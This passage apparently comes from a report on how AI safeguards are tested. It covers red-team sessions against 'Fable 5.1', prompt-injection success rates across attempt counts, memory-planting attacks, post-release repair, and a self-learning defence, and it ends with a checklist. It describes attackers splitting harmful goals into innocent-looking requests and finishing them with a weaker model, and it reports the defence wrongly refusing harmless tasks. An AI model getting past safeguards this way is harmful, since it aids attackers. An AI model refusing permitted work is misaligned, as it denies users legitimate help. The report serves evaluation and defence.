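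Outside testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Fable 5.1 alone never produced a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. But in ten sessions the testers split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational and didn't reveal the target or the overall goal. Four of these sessions ended with a working exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the crucial parts.

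Anthropic replies that its policy allows the individual requests, and that it expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable 5.1. A tester could check the second claim by giving weaker models the same tasks alone, but Anthropic's account of the sessions doesn't include that comparison. The sessions also conflict with the assumption in Clymer and colleagues' model that misusers will ask a protected assistant for the same things as an unprotected one.

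Seventy-four hours is slightly less than two weeks of full-time work for one person, and Clymer and colleagues start counting attempts only after two weeks. The testers were professionals, but a novice who can buy a professional's trick doesn't need the skill to invent it. Anthropic gives total hours and requests for these tests, which aren't enough to plot success against time.

Two other firms found less. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, got useful answers to two of 100 questions with both harmful and legitimate uses, and to none of 100 plainly harmful ones.

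Anthropic rates each jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. It doesn't convert attack results into an expected number of successful attacks. It had found no jailbreak of "critical" severity for Fable 5.1. These ratings require fewer guesses than the model of misuse, but they don't put an upper bound on the total risk from many less severe jailbreaks.

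The card gives prompt injection results from a Gray Swan test with 1,804 attacks, chosen from public competitions because they worked on several models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

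Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic left out models that the competitors had attacked directly, since attacks written for a model tend to work better on it. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means nobody wrote these attacks for Fable 5.1, so the 1.0% is a result on a static test set.

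The overall attack success rate is also an average over different kinds of work. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, the attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. In about half of the coding runs, the safeguards passed the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the coding result reflects both models.

Fifteen attempts may be too few. VentureBeat reported tests of up to 200 attempts from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding setting, all 200 attempts failed.

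OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly has sections on fixed jailbreaks, jailbreaks that develop over a conversation, and prompt injection. Separately, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for abuse afterwards, which may stop some of these. A customer can't tell from a refusal rate how well the whole system would do, or what happens when an attacker tries again after a failed request.

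*Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an independent study, describes hundreds of thousands of attempts on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful goals. An attempt counted as a success only if at least two of three judge models confirmed it. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked, but the strongest adaptive search succeeded on 11.5% of the goals against Opus 4.8.

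Some published tests measure what models can do without their safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, describes attacks by these models on a simulated company network, with their safeguards against hacking disabled. Such results help to estimate the risk from an unprotected assistant, but they can't show how well the safeguards work.

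Slow attacks are a larger gap in testing. An attacker might plant text in an assistant's long-term memory that takes effect only weeks later, in an unrelated conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests attacks unfolding across several sessions. A developer who relies on existing benchmarks will miss these attacks.

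### Repair and retesting after release

After release, far more people can look for weaknesses than any developer could hire. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the developer keep its red team working, pay outsiders who report jailbreaks, and buy jailbreaks on black markets once they become cheap enough for a novice. The developer would retrain the assistant and its filters on new jailbreaks every 24 hours. Anthropic has also used a live bounty programme, which its card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists among the tests with adaptive attackers.

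A repaired defence needs to be tested again. In mid-2026, a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls. The model returned with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). As with the repaired Go programs, testers would have to attack the new classifier to learn whether it also stops close variants of that technique.

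Developers also have to decide which reports to believe. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected a claim that Fable 5 had been jailbroken. The company concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging a claim against its own product. An outside judge with access to the outputs would make such decisions easier to trust.

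A new model needs a new test even if the safeguards around it stay the same. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol less resistant to jailbreaks than before, and that it adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. A developer who relied on the earlier model's results would have missed the decline.

Retesting can also lead a developer to loosen its safeguards. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as earlier ones, but could also hinder harmless users, who could retry their requests on a less capable model. Anthropic describes a similar "safety margin", a band of mostly harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. A wider margin catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August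 2026 the company cut Fable 5's blocks on biology by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology.

### Defences that learn from attacks

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) automates some of this repair work. After an assistant finishes a task, a language model acting as judge reads everything the assistant did. If the judge finds that an attack succeeded, the system turns the failure into a general rule with warning signs and a way to respond. It files related rules under broader ones. Before each new task, it adds up to three of the most relevant rules, along with the broader rules above them, to the assistant's instructions without changing the model itself.

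The researchers tested the learned rules with two programs that adapt their jailbreaks to the defence. Against the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the first program succeeded 98% of the time with no defence, 79.7% with the best of four other defences and 17.8% with the learned rules. The second program's rates were 50%, 35.2% and 7.8%. The improvement was smaller for models that were already harder to attack. On GLM-5.2, the second program's success rate fell only from 15.6% to 8.5%.

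In a separate run on GLM-5.2, most of the defence's benefit came from the first 100 harmful requests. Attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time without the defence, 13.4% when the researchers stopped the learning after those requests, and 9.4% when they let it continue.

The rules also made the assistant more cautious. In one test, it refused none of the harmless tasks without the rules, but 5.1% of them with a fixed set of learned rules. Its score on those tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and to 63.1% when it kept learning during the test. The judge had mistaken some legitimate tasks for harmful ones, and the system then wrote rules against those legitimate tasks.

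A defence like this can learn only from attacks that succeed and that the judge detects. The judge here was the same model as the assistant, and the defence would learn nothing from an attack that fooled both. Each test also started with no rules and built them from its own attacks, so the results mainly show how well the defence handles more attacks of a kind it has already met. The stored rules give attackers a new target. Le and colleagues cite research in which planted experiences compromised self-improving assistants across several sessions.

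A defence that keeps changing is awkward to test, because each result applies only to the rules the defence had at the time. Testers would need to save a copy of the rules with each result, and repeat both the attacks and the harmless tasks whenever the rules have changed a lot.

### A checklist for reading a defence claim

- What does the claim rule out, for which attackers and with what budget?
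- Did the testers attack the complete system that people will use, including its filters and any model that takes over when a filter objects?
- Did they design attacks for this defence, and did those attacks work when they removed it?
- How many attempts did the attackers get, and was their success still rising when the test ended?
- Who ran the tests, for how long, and would they have gained from a good result?
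- Who decided what counted as a success, and can outsiders read the cases that the developer rejected?
- For a privacy defence, how exposed was the most exposed person, and how much could an attacker have guessed without that person's data?
- How many harmless requests does the defence block? A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of them will block 10,000 a day on a service that receives a million.
- How many ordinary tasks can users still complete, compared with the same system without the defence?
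- Which version did the testers attack, what would make the developer test again, and how quickly can it repair a weakness or withdraw the system?
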